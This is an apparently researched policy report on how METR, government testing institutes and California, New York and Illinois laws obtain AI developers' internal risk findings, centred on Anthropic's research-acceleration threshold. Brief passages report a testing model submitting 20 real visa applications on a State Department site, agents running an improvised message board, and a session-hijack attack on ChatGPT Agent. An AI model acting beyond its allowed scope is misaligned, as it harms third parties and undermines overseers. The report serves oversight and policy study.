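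METR's record does not show whether it is too gentle. In 2025 and in March 2026 it agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low, but a timid reviewer would have agreed even if the risk were higher. Both reviews criticised parts of the company's argument, and the second was harsher than the first. It would be a harder test if, while Anthropic could still ask METR's six researchers to return their laptops, METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use and Anthropic wanted to keep using it.

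## Did outside review change Anthropic's conclusion about AI-accelerated research?

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, a doubling that would have crossed a threshold in its safety policy. METR read the private version of that assessment, spent eleven weeks working inside the company, and reported on 5 November that Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by July. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had crossed the threshold. METR's review may have changed Anthropic's conclusion, but so may changes in the company's models and legal position during the same months.

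### Twice the earlier pace

Anthropic treats the automation of AI research as a danger in itself, because faster progress could bring on the other dangers very quickly. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold, without having any such model, if three things are true:

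- It observes or expects its models' overall abilities to improve at double the earlier rate. The new pace must be double what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI. It must also be double the fastest pace the company has sustained without that help, over at least three generations of models.
- The automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
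- Progress seems likely to speed up further if the trend continues.

Doubling the rate of AI progress more than doubles a year's gain, because progress compounds. In the policy's example, a company triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms in a year, for a ninefold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain, so a company moving at double the rate would gain 81-fold in one year. At 1.97 times the old rate, it would gain about 76-fold. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell 76 from 81, so "just under two" and "two" are practically the same finding.

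Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. The company plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats, including threats from its own staff and models. It also plans ambitious security research and more systematic tests of its models' behaviour. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

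### METR's objections in May

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. The most capable model covered was Claude Opus 4.6. The evidence included a survey of how Anthropic's staff used its models.

METR reviewed the argument in May and did not think it supported the conclusion. The survey had too few respondents, its questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people answer such surveys unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. More broadly, METR objected that Anthropic had looked for full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before taking it over.

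METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, namely its own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field. With only Anthropic's report to go on, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. The public could not have examined the original argument nearly as well as METR could because, as METR noted, the report relied heavily on material Anthropic had not published, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

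The May review did not change the February report's conclusion, which METR agreed with. It does appear to have changed the wording, since METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines they had discussed.

Outside review may have had a longer-lasting effect. METR had asked for evidence that would give earlier warning of acceleration, and in August Anthropic discussed leading indicators and how close they came to a doubling. Anthropic had also updated the threshold itself since its previous Risk Report. But the company had its own evidence that partial automation mattered. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

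### Two versions of the August report

The public version of the August report was fairly reassuring about the threshold. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), it found that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, but it thought its models had since become a key reason the faster pace continued.

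Anthropic was less sure in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which it considered more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, according to both Brinsa and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

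Anthropic has a reasonable defence. If it thought the true figure was probably lower than its central estimate, "less than two" was its honest best guess. Most of the researchers who worked on the question, at METR as well as at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by 15 July, the date the report describes. Under the policy, Anthropic crosses the threshold only if it observes or expects a doubling, not if it merely thinks one is plausible. OpenAI has sometimes been stricter, treating a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out. By that standard, what Anthropic reported privately would have counted as crossing the threshold.

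The public version still gave readers the wrong impression of how close the call was. It is also hard to see what secret the vaguer wording protected. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's November review but left in the 1.97 figure, so by then it evidently did not think the figure would help a competitor.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's second review went much deeper. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, but did not ask to try the unreleased models.

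Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. AP (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which omits the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks. METR's evidence is much weaker for open-ended work, where results are hard to grade.

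The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny reports that METR estimated scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers uncertainty about each model's score but not METR's choices in fitting the trend. Other ways of fitting the trend gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fit the data about equally well.

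When METR added models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The table converts these estimates into the policy's example, but only as an illustration, because METR measured test scores and the example is about computing power and algorithms.

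| Pace compared with before | Yearly gain in the policy's example | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9-fold | The policy's baseline |
| 1.3 | 17-fold | Low figure that would not have surprised METR |
| 1.4 | 22-fold | METR's estimate with all developers' models |
| 1.9 | 65-fold | METR's main benchmark estimate |
| 1.97 | 76-fold | METR's calculation from the private August report |
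| 2 | 81-fold | Anthropic's threshold |
| 3 | 729-fold | High figure that would not have surprised METR |

A sceptic who had only the public evidence could reasonably put Anthropic well short of the threshold.

The threshold also depends on what caused the acceleration. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. It thought that factors other than AI had played a large role in late 2025 (one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest), but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On that estimate, if the pace had doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR called the judgement very uncertain, but the policy's test is only whether automation could plausibly account for much of the doubling.

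In informal polls on Anthropic's messaging system, staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explained why this much higher figure may still be compatible with a doubling.

In the policy's example, if computing power still triples each year, an 81-fold gain requires algorithms to become 27 times more efficient instead of 3 times, which is three years' normal progress in one. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If computing power matters as much as their labour, tripling the pace of discovery takes about nine times the labour. Faster discovery also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra put the necessary speed-up at perhaps tenfold. That is close to what the staff reported, although emoji votes are poor evidence and Cotra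 called the estimate very uncertain.

Cotra, who had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the unredacted version, concluded from the public text that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR published its review of the August report on the same day as the assessment. In that review, it judged the risk low and said it was only plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. The conclusions differ partly because Cotra was writing about October and METR's review was about July.

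### What the redactions hid

METR could publish its main conclusions but not most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the removed details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster.

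This is a better reason than companies usually have for secrecy. The danger is that AI progress will become too fast, and explaining why one company is progressing quickly could help others do the same. But the hidden material included METR's reasons for thinking AI was now the main cause, its analysis of what might slow progress down, and Anthropic's forecasts for future models. Outsiders would need all of these to judge whether the company had met the threshold. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

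Zvi Mowshowitz was willing to accept the trade. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz wished for fewer redactions but preferred a heavily cut report to none. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still.)

### Three versions of a securities filing

Anthropic announced its new conclusion in its registration statement, a document that American companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed the first version on 26 October and amended it twice in the next fifteen days.

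Anthropic originally warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for significant acceleration, though it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reports that the company based this on internal estimates and its expectations for future models.

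The second amendment, on 10 November, removed the sentence about current models. Anthropic now said it had determined that it met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and explicitly not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had written that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card's conclusion was only about that model, while the amendment was about where the company's research is going. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so someone who followed only the company's safety publications could easily have missed the change.

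A securities filing is an unusual channel for a safety finding, mainly because of the legal liability for errors. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sell the shares if the registration statement, when it took effect, was false on an important point or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Federal law protects some honest forecasts from lawsuits, but not those made in a company's first public sale of shares. Until the statement takes effect, the company can amend it to correct errors, as Anthropic did.

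Readers of a voluntary Risk Report have no right comparable to investors' to sue over the difference between "less than two" and "just below two". But the law protects investors' money rather than public safety, and it does not require the company to explain how it reached its conclusions. Anthropic gave investors a finding without saying which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

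### Did METR cause the change?

Evidence besides the dates also suggests that METR influenced Anthropic. In August, Anthropic's own estimate was just below two and its models were still improving. The policy already allowed it to rely on expectations, so it could have declared the threshold met then, but it did not. Something other than the wording of the rule must have changed by November, and METR's investigation was one of the biggest developments in between. Anthropic also had to read METR's drafts to redact them, so it knew the conclusions before 5 November, and quite possibly before it wrote "may imminently meet" on 2 November.

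However, before METR's team arrived, Anthropic had privately written that a doubling was plausible. After METR published its conclusions, McCandlish, one of the two officials who must approve each Risk Report, said many of them matched his own. METR may have persuaded him weeks earlier, but it is at least as likely that he already held those views before the review.

New models and data would also explain much of the change. Mowshowitz points out that the estimated speed-up was at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7 in a later card for a Haiku model, and about 1.9 once METR included newer internal models. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that one of Anthropic's own calculations in April had already given a speed-up of 4.28 times. That figure depended on measuring the new trend from Claude Opus 4.6, released only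 two months before, so it was a poor guide to the lasting pace. But it shows that Anthropic was measuring a possible acceleration before METR published its May review.

The reasons Anthropic gave in November also suggest that it was more likely responding to new forecasts than conceding METR's point. METR had argued from acceleration it could already see in the company's data, while Anthropic relied on what it expected next. This is only moderate evidence, because METR had seen some of the same forecasts, and Anthropic would also have had reason to cite forecasts if it wanted to avoid admitting that it had been wrong in August.

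The lawyers' caution is harder to separate from METR's influence. Once METR had said publicly that Anthropic might have crossed the threshold in July, it would have looked risky for Anthropic to state in a filing that no current model had crossed it, because a shareholder could later have quoted METR in court. If the lawyers reasoned this way, outside review changed what Anthropic disclosed without changing what its executives believed.

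METR probably had more effect on when and how openly Anthropic declared the threshold met than on whether the company thought it was close, but this is a guess from circumstantial evidence. METR's effect on public knowledge is much clearer, because without its review nobody outside the company would have learned how close the private estimate was to two.

Anthropic could settle most of the question with dated documents: its internal estimates for each month from July to November, the day METR's first draft arrived, the successive drafts of the determination, and the lawyers' comments on the three filings. If the company's estimate had passed two before METR's draft arrived, new data likely changed the conclusion. If the estimate barely moved but the determination changed within days of METR's draft, the change was due to METR. Mowshowitz has endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic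 for what it knows about the acceleration, which could also cover these documents.

For later reviews, the company could use an easier method and write down its own estimate, and what evidence would change it, before reading an outside reviewer's draft. Similarly, a clinical trial's monitoring committee follows a statistical plan written before anyone sees the results.

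## What do government testing institutes receive?

METR could compare Anthropic's private estimate with its public wording because Anthropic had shown it both. The US and British governments each run an institute that tests AI models, often before release, but officials there do not necessarily read company assessments too.

An AI company can give a government testing institute access to a model, or tell it what the company's internal safety review concluded. An institute with access runs its own tests and sends the results back to the company. Those tests show officials what the model can do, but officials need the review's conclusions to judge whether the company understands its model and is telling the public what the review found.

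### Two institutes that work by agreement

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, inside the government's technology department, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025, NIST (2025) described plans to turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By late October 2026, it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

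The British government said from the start that its institute was not a regulator. In November 2024, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised to legislate within a year to make developers' voluntary commitments binding, but the year passed without a law. The US centre's mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. The examples don't include a model pursuing aims of its own. The centre must also guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

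Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements with the US testing institute in August 2024. They agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. A spokesperson told Axios that the government had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities and that they were still in effect (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

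### What the testers see

By May 2026, the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

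The centre is also building its own tests with Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models. The first, DualChem, has 600 chemistry questions that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. FedScoop reports that the roughly 30 models Scale tested were generally about 50% accurate, and that the best reached about 67%. Models that identified a question as possibly dangerous still usually answered it. Scale keeps the questions private so developers can't train models on them.

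An institute could use such a test to check a company's claim that its model is bad at chemistry, but not to find out whether staff had ignored a warning or how quickly the company's research was speeding up. METR needed interviews and internal data for that.

### How testing changed ChatGPT Agent

The institutes' work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, is a well-documented example of what they do with access, though it dates from July 2025. OpenAI and NIST both described the work that September.

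The US centre used its early access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the version on sale. It found two security flaws that could let an attacker take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. According to NIST, OpenAI's engineers at first believed that other protections made the flaws impossible to exploit. The centre then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day of the report.

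The British institute began testing OpenAI's defences against biological misuse in May, about two months before the launch. OpenAI gave it non-public material, including the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations and models without the usual refusals. The institute sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its safeguards in response.

Outside testers showed OpenAI's engineers that they were wrong, which is a good argument for outside testing. But cooperation was easy in this case. Both sides wanted the flaws fixed, and the repair was quick. The US centre also found two flaws when the product was already on sale, so OpenAI did not have to choose between fixing them and meeting a launch date.

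### Do companies pass on their own conclusions?

In the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic promised to give both institutes a "minimally redacted" copy of its capabilities report, and said that both had tested the model before release. The copy would give officials the company's finding and much of the reasoning behind it. On launch day, however, Anthropic still described sharing the report as a future step, so the institutes may not have read it until customers already had the model.

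It is less clear whether the institutes now see the private version of Anthropic's Risk Reports or only the public one. On its Transparency Hub, which it updated in July 2026, Anthropic lists both institutes among its outside testers. Its description of who gets the Risk Reports mentions the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and "independent external parties", but neither institute by name.

OpenAI made a broader promise in July 2025, when it signed a legally non-binding memorandum with the British government and agreed to share technical information about capabilities and security risks with the institute. "Technical information" could include the Safety Advisory Group's conclusions, or it could mean only test scores.

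President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest AI models to report the results of their safety tests to the US government. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Promises to warn governments

Some developers have promised to contact governments if a model becomes dangerous enough.

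| Promise | When it applies | Who decides whether it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 (2025, since replaced) | A model needs stronger protections than the company's basic standard | Anthropic |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework (2026) | A model reaches a critical threshold and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety | Google |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others made at a summit in Seoul (2024) | A company has details of its safety work that it can't publish | Each company, "as appropriate" |

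Anthropic's promise had the lowest threshold, but read literally, it covered only models that required stronger protections. In May 2025, the company gave Claude Opus 4 those protections as a precaution and said it had not determined whether the model definitely required them. Anthropic had been open about the decision, so the wording mattered little in that case, but a less forthcoming company could use the same gap to stay quiet about a model it was unsure of.

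Google's threshold for disclosure is much higher. If Google believes its safeguards work, the risk no longer counts as "unmitigated" and the company need not tell anyone. Officials would then have no chance to check the safeguards, although Google's judgement of them is probably the one that most needs a second opinion.

### What can an institute do with a worrying result?

Suppose the US centre tests Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, a week before its launch and finds a way round its filters in two hours. Heron's developer thinks few attackers would manage it and wants to go ahead with the launch.

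The centre can argue with the company, and it can probably warn other parts of the government, since it convenes a task force called TRAINS, made up of experts from several agencies who may have helped with the test. But it can't stop the launch. NIST's announcement of the May agreements contains nothing about delaying a release, or about whether the centre may publish a result over a company's objection.

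The institutes sometimes publish their findings. In November 2024, they released a joint report on their tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four weeks after Anthropic released the model. They called the findings preliminary because they had had limited time. The US centre has also assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. It doesn't need the developer's permission to test such a model and owes the developer no confidentiality, so its public account of a Chinese model may be franker than its account of one from a US company such as Anthropic.

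### The June order and its unpublished framework

President Trump created a second testing route on 2 June 2026. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, intelligence and security agencies assess models' hacking abilities with classified tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

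Because the order says "up to" 30 days, a company could offer two days and still comply. The order also states that it creates no licensing or preclearance requirement. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman who co-chairs the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, criticized the order as too permissive.

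The exchange is again about models. Under the order, agencies may share their assessments with developers, but developers are not asked for theirs. The order also does not mention the US centre, although NIST's director has a consulting role. The Commerce Department declined to answer questions about the omission, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the details of its voluntary AI testing framework with developers, but it did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs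 aren't happy* that smaller developers were unhappy about this. Their complaint is understandable, because they can hardly prepare for a test whose rules only their larger rivals have seen.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In October, the Trump administration began asking companies to report what had gone wrong. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes the creation of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force under Clayton. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

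Its leaders nevertheless warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" after an incident at Anthropic. A model in testing was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

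The task force adopted its charter on 15 October. The charter gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should deal with the technology. Emil Michael, a defence under secretary, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

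A day later, NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains their central term, "control incident". In a control incident, an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, compromising the limits its operator had set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker's instructions were the main cause. The practices also cover near-misses, and provide ways to share information about control incidents and near-misses with the three agencies.

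Companies that follow the practices would preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agent did, look for the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. An agency that received the results would learn what a company had concluded about its own failure, which is much closer to an internal finding than a test score is. OpenAI's staff noticed their agents' improvised message board weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Under these practices, they might have recognised it as a near-miss worth reporting, but only if they had understood its significance.

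But the company still decides whether to report, and only after an incident or a near miss. If Heron's review group concluded that the model could help a novice make a weapon, but no agent had misbehaved, it would have nothing to send through this channel.

### Does sharing have to be voluntary to be candid?

Confidentiality has advantages. Companies are more willing to give a testing institute an unreleased model with its safeguards off if they trust the institute to keep what it learns confidential. Publishing a way to get round a filter would help attackers until the company fixed the filter, and published test questions soon lose their value. Hoefer adds that a candid incident report can show what engineers knew and when, which helps prevent the next failure but could also help anyone suing the company.

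Supporters of keeping the arrangement voluntary usually argue that compulsion would make companies defensive. Companies would send only what their lawyers approved, or overwhelm the agency with documents, as drug companies have done to the FDA. OpenAI might have taken longer than a day to fix ChatGPT Agent's flaws if the report had also started an enforcement case.

Government institutes design their own tests, but they can test a closed model before release only if the company agrees to supply it. Critics say the public has to take too much on trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims rely "entirely" on tests by companies or by vendors they choose, which overlooks the institutes' tests. The organisation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's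 high-stakes outputs purely on "institutional faith", without evidence they can verify.

Most of the reasons for secrecy concern details and don't explain why an institute couldn't publish a short notice saying that it had tested a model, on what dates, in which areas, and whether it had raised a concern that the company left unresolved. Ethics boards in NIH-supported trials get a summary of roughly this kind. A company with an unresolved concern would dislike the notice, but it would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

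Confidential reports can be compulsory. Drug companies must send safety reports to the FDA, yet a trial's interim results stay secret. A similar law for AI could require companies to tell an institute what their reviews concluded and still keep the reports confidential.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill introduced in September 2025 by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would go further. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, bar companies from deploying advanced models unless they take part, and fine violators at least $1 million a day. Officials could demand any information the programme needed, such as code, training data and model weights. These are all evidence for a risk assessment, but the general wording could also cover a company's own assessment. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term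 ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a narrower framework that would require companies to disclose the role AI plays in developing their new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The proposal is not yet backed by a bill, but it covers the kind of finding that government testers are least likely to discover themselves.

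## What must developers tell California, New York and Illinois?

Federal testers depend largely on what companies choose to tell them, but California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large AI developers to report some of their own conclusions. California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Senate Bill 53, or SB 53), was the first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws borrow much of its wording and take effect on 1 January 2027.

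SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new model, a report summarising their risk assessments. They must also send confidential summaries about the models they use internally to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

### Who must report, and about which dangers

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) distinguishes two sizes of company. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetical operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue would have to publish its model's release date and intended uses, but nothing about its risk assessments.

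A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
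- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes the lawful activities of the federal government and information that people could easily find elsewhere. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

SB 53 doesn't mention the automation of AI research, which Anthropic's policy counts as a danger. A company that found its research had doubled in speed could argue that the finding was not an assessment of catastrophic risk, unless it had also assessed whether the faster pace made losing control of a model more likely.

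### What the public receives

A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous abilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its handling of risks from internal use. The company sets the thresholds itself. Once the company publishes the framework, it is legally required to follow it, but it can rewrite the framework later. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, so the public may learn of a loosened rule a month after the company adopted it.

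The second public document accompanies each new or substantially modified model. In it, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card that contains all this is enough. Because the summary must include results, the company has to publish what it found as well as what it decided. But it may publish the document at the same time as the model, which is too late for outsiders to object before the release.

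Companies may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 doesn't expressly give any official the right to read the full text. The attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue.

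### What Cal OES receives

SB 53 requires large developers to send Cal OES "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their frontier models. This partly fills the gap that system cards leave for unreleased models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing.

The word "any" in California's law could cover outside assessments as well as a company's own reviews. On a literal reading, METR's private reports to four companies in early 2026 were assessments of risk from internal use, so the companies owed California a summary of them. It is not publicly known whether the companies read the law this way.

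Cal OES must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries are also exempt from the state's public-records law, so a journalist cannot get one through a records request. The legislature's stated reason was that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required companies to publish assessments of internal use. Legislators removed that requirement days before the final vote, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

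### What can a summary leave out?

SB 53 lists four things that the published report must summarise, but doesn't specify what the confidential summary must contain. Its redaction rules require a company to explain what it has left out and why, but they apply only to published documents, so the company doesn't have to give Cal OES the same explanation for the confidential summary.

Suppose 300 engineers at Heron's developer use the model for two months before its release, with the filters off. The 80-page review of this internal use records Heron's score of 68 against the warning level of 60, a trial in which the monitoring system missed one in ten dangerous requests, and an objection from two reviewers who wanted fewer people to have access. The review group still concludes that the risk is low.

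The developer could probably comply by sending Cal OES a single paragraph saying that it had assessed one model under its published framework and judged the catastrophic risk from internal use to be low. An official reading it would not learn which model was assessed, what the score was, or that there had been a monitoring failure and a disagreement.

The main limit is SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it. The ban covers the summaries as well as published documents. The developer would break the law if it wrote that Heron had scored below every warning level, and might break it by praising its monitoring without mentioning the missed requests. Simply leaving out the score is much harder to call misleading, and the ban exempts statements that a company made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

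A company can also decide when to report. It might propose a summary every six months to match its internal reports, and SB 53 gives Cal OES no express power to refuse a reasonable schedule. If the company makes no assessment during a period, it has nothing to summarise. It can't avoid assessments forever, because it must follow a framework that must describe how it assesses internal use, though it writes that framework itself.

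SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a secrecy clause in a military contract could keep a finding from California altogether.

Only California's attorney general can enforce these duties, by suing for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that could have to pay it. The ban on misleading statements also applies to smaller frontier developers, but they don't face this fine because the penalty clause covers only large ones.

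### From the portal to a reader

Cal OES has built a secure portal where developers file their summaries. Developers and members of the public can also use it to report safety incidents, for which SB 53 has separate deadlines. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* gives short instructions for the portal, which repeat the statute's wording about summaries and don't specify what one should contain.

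There is almost no public information about what Cal OES does with the summaries. It has not announced how many it has received, which companies sent them or whether its staff asked any questions. The law requires Cal OES to review the incident reports it gets from developers, but doesn't require it to review the summaries or do anything else with them. The clause that allows it to forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government does not mention summaries. Its first annual report, due by January 2027, will cover only incidents.

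Someone probably reads the summaries, and the law doesn't clearly forbid Cal OES from warning the governor about an alarming one. The agency has gained at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who helped write a long study of SB 53 at the University of Oxford before joining. But even expert staff can't do much with a summary that is one reassuring paragraph, and SB 53 doesn't expressly empower the agency to demand the assessment it summarizes.

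### New York's and Illinois's versions

Under New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, large developers must send the summaries to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They must do so every three months, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a guide by the law firm Wiley. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* reports that the office may share the summaries with other government bodies at its discretion. California's law leaves open whether its summaries can be shared this way.

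The New York office may also adopt rules to implement the act, as IRMI notes. It could use this power to specify what a summary must contain, such as test scores, known safeguard failures and disagreements among reviewers. California has moved away from this kind of flexibility. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the law's main definitions, but in the final version the Department of Technology only recommends changes to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025).

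Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. Its rules on summaries closely follow California's, but it also requires a yearly independent audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the other two states.

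| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
| Recipient of internal-use summaries | Cal OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
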